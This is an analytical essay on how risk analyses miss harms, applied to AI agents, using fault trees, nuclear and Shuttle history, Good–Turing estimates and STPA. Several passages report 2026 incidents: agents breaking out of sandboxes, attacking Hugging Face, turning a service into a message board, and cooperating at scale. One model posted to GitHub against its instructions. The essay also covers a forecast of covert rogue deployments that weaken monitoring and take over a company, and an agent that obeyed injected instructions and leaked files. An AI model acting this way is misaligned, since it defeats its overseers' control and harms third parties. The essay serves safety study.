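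A longer horizon encourages people to give agents longer jobs, and a longer run is more likely to include a harmful action, even though a longer horizon does not by itself raise the hazard per action. If a firm replaces ten short runs with one long run that has the same total number of actions, the average number of failures stays the same, but there are nine fewer occasions when someone might check the work.

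Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that models did much worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its earlier assessment, METR gave poor strategic judgment as one reason to doubt that agents could keep a rogue deployment going. If that weakness persists, the robustness of such deployments may grow more slowly than the time horizon. But designing a good test and hiding from a security team are different skills, and nobody has shown that they improve together.

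### Forecasts made since July

Cotra made the most specific new forecast in a post published in late August. Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. The post also describes how this could lead to a full takeover, with the agents recruiting newer models, weakening the monitoring and gradually gaining control of the company's research. The six-month forecast covers only setting up the deployment, and Cotra gives no probabilities for the later steps.

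The forecast's deadline is the end of February 2027, but it will be hard to score because it concerns what agents are able to do. If no such deployment is found, agents may have been incapable of it, may not have tried, or may have succeeded undetected. A test in which agents try to hide from a real security team would provide more evidence than waiting.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks four leading AI models for probabilities and publishes the median in its Automated AI Risk Outlook. On 10 September 2026, the models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe, again meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, were higher than those of LEAP's experts.

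| AI-caused catastrophe | LEAP experts, May–June | AI models, September |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The difference cannot be attributed to the July attack, because the forecasters changed along with the date. To isolate the attack's effect, the institute would need answers from the same models with and without information about it. The four forecasters also gave widely different estimates, from 1.5% to 7.5% by 2050. When they assumed faster progress over the following six months than they expected, their estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

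The Forecasting Research Institute defends the use of models by noting that one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. That is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve within months, but much weaker evidence of skill on questions about 2050, for which no person or model has a track record. The four models may also share errors because they all come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

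Other updates since July concern the speed of AI development. METR's study of research at Anthropic found that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In response, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shifted strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon. Davidson shifted only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration afterwards, because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

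Outsiders can't fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Faster development would make any forecast about agents go out of date sooner, but it would not show that the agents were more dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

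LEAP's experts have not yet had a comparable chance to revise their answers, because the institute planned to devote the next wave to AI's benefits. Some of their existing forecasts can be checked fairly soon. For example, they expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The total will combine AI-assisted fraud with every other kind, so even an accurate forecast would provide little evidence about agents.

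A forecast's score can also depend heavily on the exact wording of the question. The panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

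## How much do risk analyses leave out?

Forecasters can give a probability only to events that somebody has thought to ask about, and a firm can plan only for failures it has thought of. Suppose the firm in the records example lists everything it thinks its agents might do wrong. The list can fall short in four ways.

| Gap | What the firm assumed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm, wrong probability | One harmful sequence per million changes | Ten per million |
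| Known harm, unexpected path | Agents might delete records by misreading an instruction | An agent deletes them after finding an administrator's password in a customer's notes |
| Harm nobody listed | Nothing | An agent emails customers and promises them refunds |
| Listed harm, dismissed | An engineer warned that agents might leave one another messages in the notes field, but colleagues thought it far-fetched | They do |

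With the wrong probability, the firm estimates its expected loss at $36,500 a year instead of $365,000, but it would soon notice the error because it would have an incident every day instead of every ten days. If the firm left out or dismissed a harm, it can't learn of that mistake from its logs until the harm happens.

Which gap applies also depends on how specific the list of risks is. An entry such as "agents misuse data" covers almost any incident, so few will look like omissions. But the entry is too vague to prompt a specific precaution, such as moving passwords out of the customer notes.

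### The car that wouldn't start

People are poor at noticing what a list lacks, even when they know the subject. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram of a failure's possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

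Some students saw the full tree. Others saw a version that left out either the starting, ignition and mischief branches or the battery, fuel and engine branches. Anyone who noticed the omission should have added the missing causes' entire share to "all other problems".

| Group | "Other" with full tree | "Other" with pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
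| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved 16% of the missing share in one version and 28% in the other. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, although only 29 mechanics took part.

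A second study by the same team replicated the result. People who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall, so an incomplete list may lower the total estimate as well as distort its parts.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the effect again and tested three explanations for it. They found that it arose mainly because people struggle to think of unlisted causes. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made the problem worse, but trust in whoever drew the tree explained none of it. More recent evidence concerns a related effect, in which the way a question divides the possibilities changes people's estimates. An entry in FORRT's replication database, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, records a 2025 replication that mostly succeeded but found some weaker effects. That replication did not repeat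 the fault-tree experiment.

The experiment removed causes that participants could have named if asked, so it measures how easily people overlook what they already know. An analyst of a new technology has the harder job of imagining causes that nobody knows yet.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems no list of parts can be good enough. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a NASA-funded paper, summarises his theory. Problems arise from "baffling, hidden interactions" that can jump from one part of a system to another. They become disasters when the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another with too little slack for operators to work out what is happening.

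A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so engineers who check every part have checked very few of the ways the parts might interact. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. An analyst who gave each system a 1% chance of failing and treated the failures as independent would have put the chance of losing all five at one in 10 billion.

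Researchers who study organisations with strong safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, object that good management can prevent most of these accidents. Benjamin and colleagues list four principles from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme: leaders who put safety first, backup staff as well as backup equipment, a culture of reliability, and learning from mistakes. They write that these principles counter the dangers Perrow described.

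Neither position is easy to test. Perrow's claim that accidents are bound to happen eventually is compatible with any safety record so far. His critics chose to study organisations because they had few accidents, and some of those organisations may have been lucky.

OpenAI's tests in July 2026 fit half of Perrow's theory. A service for installing software became a message board and a route to the internet, which is the kind of hidden interaction he described. But the tests were not tightly coupled, since staff had seen the first signs two months earlier, and the critics explain that part better.

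### The 1975 reactor study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear plant from the failure rates of its parts. Sixty people worked on it over three years, tracing thousands of possible accidents. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They admitted they could not prove their list complete, but thought it unlikely "that an accident was overlooked which would significantly change the overall risk".

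By 2014 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, an average of 0.75 core melts would be expected in that time. Three well-known accidents had happened: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the rate were right for all reactors, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%.

How far the estimate fell short depends on how core melts are counted. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, give a range of three to five, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count as one core melt or three. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, gives a total of 11, which includes smaller meltdowns at mostly older reactors.

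| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three well-known accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 4 times |
| Fukushima's reactors counted separately | 5 | 15,000 | 7 times |
| Smaller meltdowns added | 11 | 14,400 | 15 times |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl only | 2 | 4,000 | 10 times |

It makes sense to count Fukushima once when estimating how often accidents start, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and three times when estimating how many reactors melt. The last row exaggerates the error because the count stops just after an accident.

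The 1975 study (WASH-1400) covered only US water-cooled reactors, which excludes Chernobyl and many of the older plants. Three Mile Island is the only accident among those reactors, and one accident can't establish a rate. It happened after about 400 US reactor-years, by which point the study's rate implied only a 2% chance of a core melt. Even so, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study's probability for a release of that kind.

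Experts disagreed about the study's probabilities long before Fukushima. An official review in 1978 could not determine whether they were too high or too low, but found the error ranges "greatly understated", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimates were most likely 12 times too high. If that were true of core melts, the expected number worldwide by 2014 would have been 0.06, so the later accidents are strong evidence against it. Both reviews agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

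Of the three accidents, Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already knew about. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments helped turn a fault into a meltdown, and the study had not included that factor. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's estimate, so the study may have been roughly right about the risks it included. However, this result rests on three cases, and their classification is debatable. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, credit the study with correctly predicting several details of Three Mile Island.

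### Why the largest losses go missing

Sornette and colleagues also compared losses from 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. They found that losses ten times larger were only about a fifth as common. By their estimate, risk analyses had underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

That factor is probably too high, because the 1975 study's property figures left out damage to the plant itself, which the incident database includes. The database also covers many kinds of nuclear facility, while the analysts' curve was for 100 power reactors.

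The proposed explanation is still useful for other technologies. Sornette and colleagues think analysts neglect cascades, in which each failure may set off a larger one. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of triggering another that does three times as much damage. Each step then adds 1.5 times (0.5 × 3) as much expected harm as the step before. If the chain can run for ten steps and an analyst follows only the first three, the analysis includes less than 5% of the expected harm.

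Failures can become less frequent without becoming less severe. After Chernobyl, the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70%, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the proportion that were severe. Similarly, if a firm's AI agents fail less often than they did last year, its worst possible failure may still be just as large.

Engineers who use these methods know many of their limits. Sornette and colleagues explain that specialists use the analyses mainly to give regulators, designers and operators a shared basis for discussing safety, and do not treat the totals as the true risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies comparing the totals with history "almost universally" find them too low. However, these studies draw on the same few major accidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

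### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost two Space Shuttles and their crews in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. A news story on the spaceflight website collectSPACE gives managers' and engineers' early estimates of the risk, and Benjamin and colleagues reproduce estimates from formal studies.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Average losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
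| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

The chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right. Two losses are enough to rule out the managers' estimate, but not to show whether the engineers or the Weatherwax analysis came closer.

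Long after the Shuttle accidents, NASA worked out what the risk had been at each stage of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the accidents exposed them. It also rose at times. When NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, more debris struck the Shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues.

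The hindsight estimate of the risk of disaster on each early shuttle flight was roughly 1 in 10. At that rate, NASA had only an 8% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last one. NASA may have been lucky, or the estimate may be too high because the analysts who made it knew which parts had failed.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed from NASA's model the knowledge gained from the two accidents. Without that knowledge, a detailed analysis before Challenger's last flight would have given a risk about one-fifth of the hindsight estimate. This fivefold difference reflects only the causes that these accidents revealed, so both figures still leave out any danger that never caused a loss.

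Both disasters came from dangers that were at least partly known. Engineers at the company that made Challenger's boosters had advised against launching in the cold because they feared the rubber seals would fail. Foam had struck Shuttles before Columbia was lost without destroying one, which made the strikes easy to regard as a maintenance problem. The analysts had listed the parts, but managers had dismissed the warnings.

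### Feared harms that did not come

Reactors and the Shuttle are famous examples partly because they failed. A fair assessment of risk analysis must also include predicted disasters that did not happen, and the best known is the year 2000 computer problem.

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Engineers feared that computers would treat 2000 as 1900 and that banks, power grids and other services would break down. Firms and governments worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and 2000 arrived with only scattered faults.

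This outcome fits two opposite explanations. The danger may have been real and the repairs effective, or the danger may have been exaggerated and much of the money wasted. Suppose a quiet new year had a 95% chance under the first explanation and a 99% chance under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should move only from 50% to 51% in favour of exaggeration.

Comparing places that prepared differently helps more. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy did much less and had little trouble. This is evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not proof, because countries with fewer old systems had less to repair and everyone benefited when software makers fixed their products.

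Discussing a danger can make it seem more likely. In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised the remote possibility that genetically engineered organisms could escape from laboratories and cause harm. Slovic and colleagues describe how speculation then grew until leading researchers regretted raising the possibility. In a related study, people estimated that botulism killed 183 Americans a year, when it killed two, and that diabetes killed 1,476, when it killed 38,950. People may therefore underestimate the probability of risks missing from a list and overestimate that of its most vivid entries, so listing many frightening possibilities does not necessarily make an analysis cautious.

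### What people foresaw before July 2026

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, appeared about two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The institute had run exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants handled a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

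In February 2026 the institute published a method for spotting loss of control early. The institute sees five of the method's warning signs in the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that summer: taking resources without authorization, deception, manipulation, scheming and pursuing the wrong goal. The other warning signs included self-preservation and drift in a model's behaviour.

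The institute deserves credit for naming these behaviours in advance, but its categories are so broad that many incidents would fit them. Its warning about monitoring also came true in an unexpected way. OpenAI already had software that could check its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it during the tests.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* of February 2026, Mariami Tkeshelashvili described many AI risks as "known unknowns", meaning that people know the risks exist but not how they will appear. In August, the institute still listed how agents had collaborated as an open question.

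| Feature of the attack | Earlier warning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke out of a test environment | Models had tried to do so in earlier tests | Probability too low |
| Nobody at OpenAI stopped them in time | The 2025 exercises found monitoring and response too weak | Dismissed |
| The software service became a message board | None before May; OpenAI staff then saw it happen | Unexpected path, then dismissed |
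| Agents attacked to fool a scorer that did not exist | None known | Unexpected path |
| Hundreds of agents cooperated | The Delphi study had listed collusion, but only in general terms | Probability too low and unexpected path |

The earlier models' safe record may have contributed to the low probability. The institute notes that OpenAI's earlier models had run into the same weakness in the sandbox and given up. Anyone who took those attempts as evidence that the sandbox was secure would have been relying on models to give up, and OpenAI had trained the new model to persist.

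Another test, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, also gave a warning. One of its models spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so it could post its results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its instructions were to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Before May, apparently nobody had considered the message board as a path. By July, OpenAI staff had seen it in use but let the tests continue. More brainstorming would have added little by then, because the company already had the information it needed to stop the tests.

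The events of July 2026 include no clear example of a harm that nobody had listed. Security teams have worried about stolen code and passwords for decades, and AI researchers had long discussed agents escaping from tests. The route, the motive and the number of agents involved surprised even close observers. But this classification relies on what people outside OpenAI had written. Only the company's own plans for the test could show which of these dangers its staff had considered and what probabilities they had assigned to them.

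## How can a risk analysis allow for harms nobody has listed?

Even without a complete list of harms, an analyst can estimate how likely the analysis is to be wrong and search for what it leaves out. A firm can also limit the damage from a failure, whatever its cause.

### Correcting for a flawed analysis

Suppose the firm in the records example calculates that its agents have a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the customer database and every backup. The figure is right only if the analysis behind it is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg add the chance that it isn't:

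P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, A means that the analysis is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. If the analysis has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the disaster would have a one-in-1,000 chance in that case, the corrected probability is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possible flaw. With the same two assumptions, other estimates change as follows.

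| Original estimate | Corrected estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.9 in 100 | Slightly lower |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 1 in 1 million | 11 in 1 million | 11 times higher |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 in 1 million | 10,000 times higher |

Once a risk estimate is very low, more detailed calculation hardly matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake in the physics would be 10³¹ times larger than that estimate.

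The correction is worth making only when the stakes are enormous. For a $10 million database, it raises the expected loss from $10 a year to $110, but for a disaster that would kill a million people, it raises expected deaths from one a year to 11.

### Where the two extra numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that a risk analysis is flawed by looking at error rates in other work. Medical journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model put the rate at between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1% to 2% of the time. One safety study of an earlier collider needed about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall.

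That collider's safety case did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Two researchers noticed the flaw only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis still found the risk to be tiny.

None of these figures concerns AI agents. A firm could review its earlier risk analyses and count how many missed something important. If three out of 40 did, 7.5% would be a better starting point than 1%. The count would leave out flaws that haven't caused trouble yet, but it would include omissions too small to affect the chance of a disaster.

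The probability of disaster if the analysis is flawed is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. One option is the rate at which comparable firms suffer the same disaster from any cause. If one firm in 1,000 loses its database and all its backups each year, the figure in the example is reasonable. But changing that figure to one in ten raises the corrected estimate from 11 in a million to about 1,000 in a million, so an analyst should publish a range.

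A second analysis can reduce the correction. If it also has a 1% chance of a flaw, and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The corrected estimate then falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. But two teams that start from the same list of harms are not independent, because they share its omissions.

### How often will something new happen?

A firm with a log of past incidents can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a kind it has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

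chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents

Suppose the firm logs 73 incidents in two years: 40 wrong merges, 18 overwritten addresses, nine deleted notes, and six others, each the only one of its kind. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6 ÷ 73, or about 8%. At 36.5 incidents a year, the firm should expect about three incidents next year of kinds that are not in its log.

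We can see why this works by leaving each incident out of the log in turn. Six of the 73 would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 72.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend the estimate to developers deciding whether to release a program. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but for a single set of reports it is often too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples, so a firm that wants a real bound has to add a margin.

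The method can also help when nothing has gone wrong yet. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs and records the different paths the program takes. In one example, the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. Any unseen crash must be on a new path, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new path.

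A firm could count its agents' behaviour in the same way. If 20 of 10,000 runs each used a combination of tools that no other run used, about 0.2% of future runs should use a new combination. Only some of those will do harm. The count would miss a harm that looks like ordinary work, such as an agent deleting the usual number of files from the wrong folder.

### Why the estimate is weaker for agents

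Good–Turing assumes that the next incident will come from the same mix as the past ones. If the firm gives its agents an email tool, the old log contains nothing about how they use it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas accept that each estimate applies only to the software as it was when the reports came in. Firms replace the models behind their agents so often that a log may be out of date before it is long enough to be useful.

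Selective reporting can push the estimate either way. METR picked 18 of its 44 published incidents because they were interesting, and unusual incidents are more likely to be the only ones of their kind. A catalogue with only one example of each type would give an estimate of 100%. If staff have to choose from a fixed list of incident types, they may put new problems into old categories, which pushes the estimate towards zero.

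A fault shared by many agents also distorts the count. If the firm had logged the Hugging Face attack as 700 incidents, one for each agent, an unprecedented event would have looked like the most familiar kind in the log. The firm should count it once. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of a new kind of incident does not measure its severity, which could range from a misspelt name to the loss of the whole database.

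### Starting from the losses

To find out what the new incidents might be, an analyst needs a method of searching. Many traditional methods start with a system's parts and ask how each could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts with the losses that people would find unacceptable. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out its five steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundaries of the system.
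2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what feedback they get.
3. Identify the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.
5. Write requirements that would prevent it.

An action can be unsafe even when nothing malfunctions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI may create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it to.

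*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has tools to list events, change events and send emails. In the example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues involved and reveals the reason for the move.

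The analysis starts with everyone the agent affects. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value prompt news, so another is a late or missing notice. STPA then asks how each action could lead to a loss. For sending an email, the standard questions give answers like these:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | It moves the meeting but tells nobody |
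| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | It tells colleagues about the medical appointment |
| The timing or order is wrong | It announces a new time before the calendar accepts the change |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It tells three of the eight people attending |

The next step is to ask why. The agent might reveal the appointment because it reads every event's details before it writes the email, and nothing marks the title as private. This suggests that emails must leave out private information unless the user approves it, and that everyone attending must be told about each change.

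Doshi and colleagues turn these into rules that separate software enforces. The software blocks any email containing details that should be kept from the recipient, and it requires an email to each person after every change. They checked a simplified model of the system with a program that searches for sequences of steps that break the rules. The program quickly found leaks when the model lacked these safeguards but found none when they were included, and the agent could still reschedule meetings with them in place.

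The rule against sending private data would also stop leaks by routes nobody imagined, as long as the data is labeled correctly. If the calendar wrongly labels the appointment's title as public, the email still goes out. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow job, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

### Applying STPA to an AI company

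In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study a hypothetical AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They based the company on real developers' published policies and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the policies specified who could expand an agent's use but not who could reduce it, and they left unclear who had the authority to pause an agent.

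These are gaps in public documents, and the companies may have filled them internally. But the question of who can pause an agent was worth asking. A few weeks later, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to its agents and let the test continue.

Another finding was that the company's monitoring had a 30-minute delay. An agent that damages 10 records a second would damage 18,000 in that time, which would cost $180,000 in the records example. A reviewer who checked only whether the company had monitoring would miss the delay.

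The results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. Using AI for the analysis also creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool and identifies hazards such as somebody tampering with the system description to steer the result, or the tool emailing a report that still contains errors.

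### Does STPA find more hazards?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, fault trees and FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), which goes through the ways each part could fail. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on software for train doors, car brakes or aircraft collision warnings.

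| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 88 minutes |

The students found more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, partly because they spent longer on it. Per minute, they found only about 10% more. The percentages are shares of the requirements that all the groups found collectively, so they leave out any requirement that every group missed. Even with STPA, students missed more than half of that collective total, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

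This is modest evidence, because each method had only three group sessions and beginners did the work. It also doesn't show that the extra requirements were important.

### Premortems and scenario exercises

A premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, takes much less effort. A team assumes that its project has already failed, and each member writes down possible reasons. The records firm might ask its staff to imagine that it is next December and the company has lost its largest customer because of the agents. Writing separately helps people raise problems they would be too polite to mention in a meeting. In one of Klein's examples, a quiet team member pointed out that a military program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

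Research on premortems is thin, according to Collins in *The premortem*. In the best-known result, from 1989, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened. Klein later described this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but the experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons. In another study, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, but this does not prove that they understood its weaknesses better.

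The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which teams of experienced managers and engineers, 101 people in all, had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel judged the answers independently. Collins reports that teams using a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding serious risks that the planners of a similar real project had missed. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the doctoral thesis on this comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

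Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring whether people can find unlisted harms. But it had only about 20 teams, and the risks of a torpedo fuse are probably easier to imagine than those of a thousand agents that can write their own programs.

In a scenario exercise, such as those the Institute for Security and Technology ran in 2025, people respond to an imaginary incident as it unfolds. These exercises are better at revealing the mistakes people would make after a failure than at finding new causes of failure, because the organisers have to invent the cause beforehand.

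### Putting rough probabilities on a wider search

STPA produces requirements without probabilities, so a firm that can't afford to meet them all needs another way to choose among them. Probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the 1975 reactor study, estimates how likely each path to harm is and how severe the harm would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies the method for systems with little history.

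In this method, assessors work through a long classification of an AI system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, assume it is as strong as it plausibly could be, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system doing something well and from doing it badly. For example, an agent with the records firm's email tool could persuade customers to reveal their passwords or mistakenly promise them all a refund, harms that would not appear on a list of ways to damage a database.

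For each scenario, the assessors then choose a broad likelihood band and one of six severity levels. They record their assumptions so that others can challenge them. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasons and revise their answers.

Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over detail, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". They recommend leaving a generous buffer for dangers that nobody foresees, but their tool's total score includes only the scenarios that somebody entered. They had released the tool only as an early version for initial user testing, and they do not report a comparison of how many hazards it finds.

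Carlucci and colleagues are more pessimistic about numbers, arguing that quantitative models don't work for loss of control because there is no accepted way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of what models tend to do are immature. Broad bands avoid false precision but don't supply the missing evidence. The bands make most sense for ordinary failures, where a firm can soon check them against its logs. For catastrophes, the written assumptions behind a score are probably more useful than the score itself.

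### Limiting the loss from an unknown cause

Every search for possible harms will miss some, so a firm also needs protection that works against harms it hasn't identified. In the records example, the Good–Turing estimate was three incidents of new kinds next year. With the daily lists of 100 records, repairing all three would cost at most $3,000, whereas with full access any one of them could cost $10 million.

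A fault shared by all the agents could still damage every agent's list at once, at a cost of $1 million. The firm normally makes 100,000 changes a day, so it can't reduce this cost by allowing fewer, but it can make the changes easier to reverse. If the database kept the old version of every record, and restoring one cost 10 cents instead of $10, the same fault would cost $10,000.

Releasing a new agent in stages can reveal unlisted harms while only a few agents can cause them. Ten agents that each do one run a day complete 300 runs in 30 days. If none of those runs fails, the firm can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. At a rate just under 1%, the full 1,000 agents would still have nearly ten failures a day. Staged release therefore catches frequent problems, but the firm still needs the cap for rare ones.

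### When harm leaves the system

A cap on records limits damage to the database, but not what happens to information after it leaves. The calendar agent did its damage with one email. Doshi and colleagues also describe an agent that followed instructions planted by an attacker, read private files on GitHub and made their contents public. The files were intact, so neither a backup nor a limit on changes or deletions would have helped.

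The harm can also grow in other people's systems. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a hypothetical chain in which careless developers use AI-written code, automated scripts exploit its weaknesses, and the same security problem spreads across critical infrastructure. Each firm might sensibly cap its own losses without anyone capping the total across firms.

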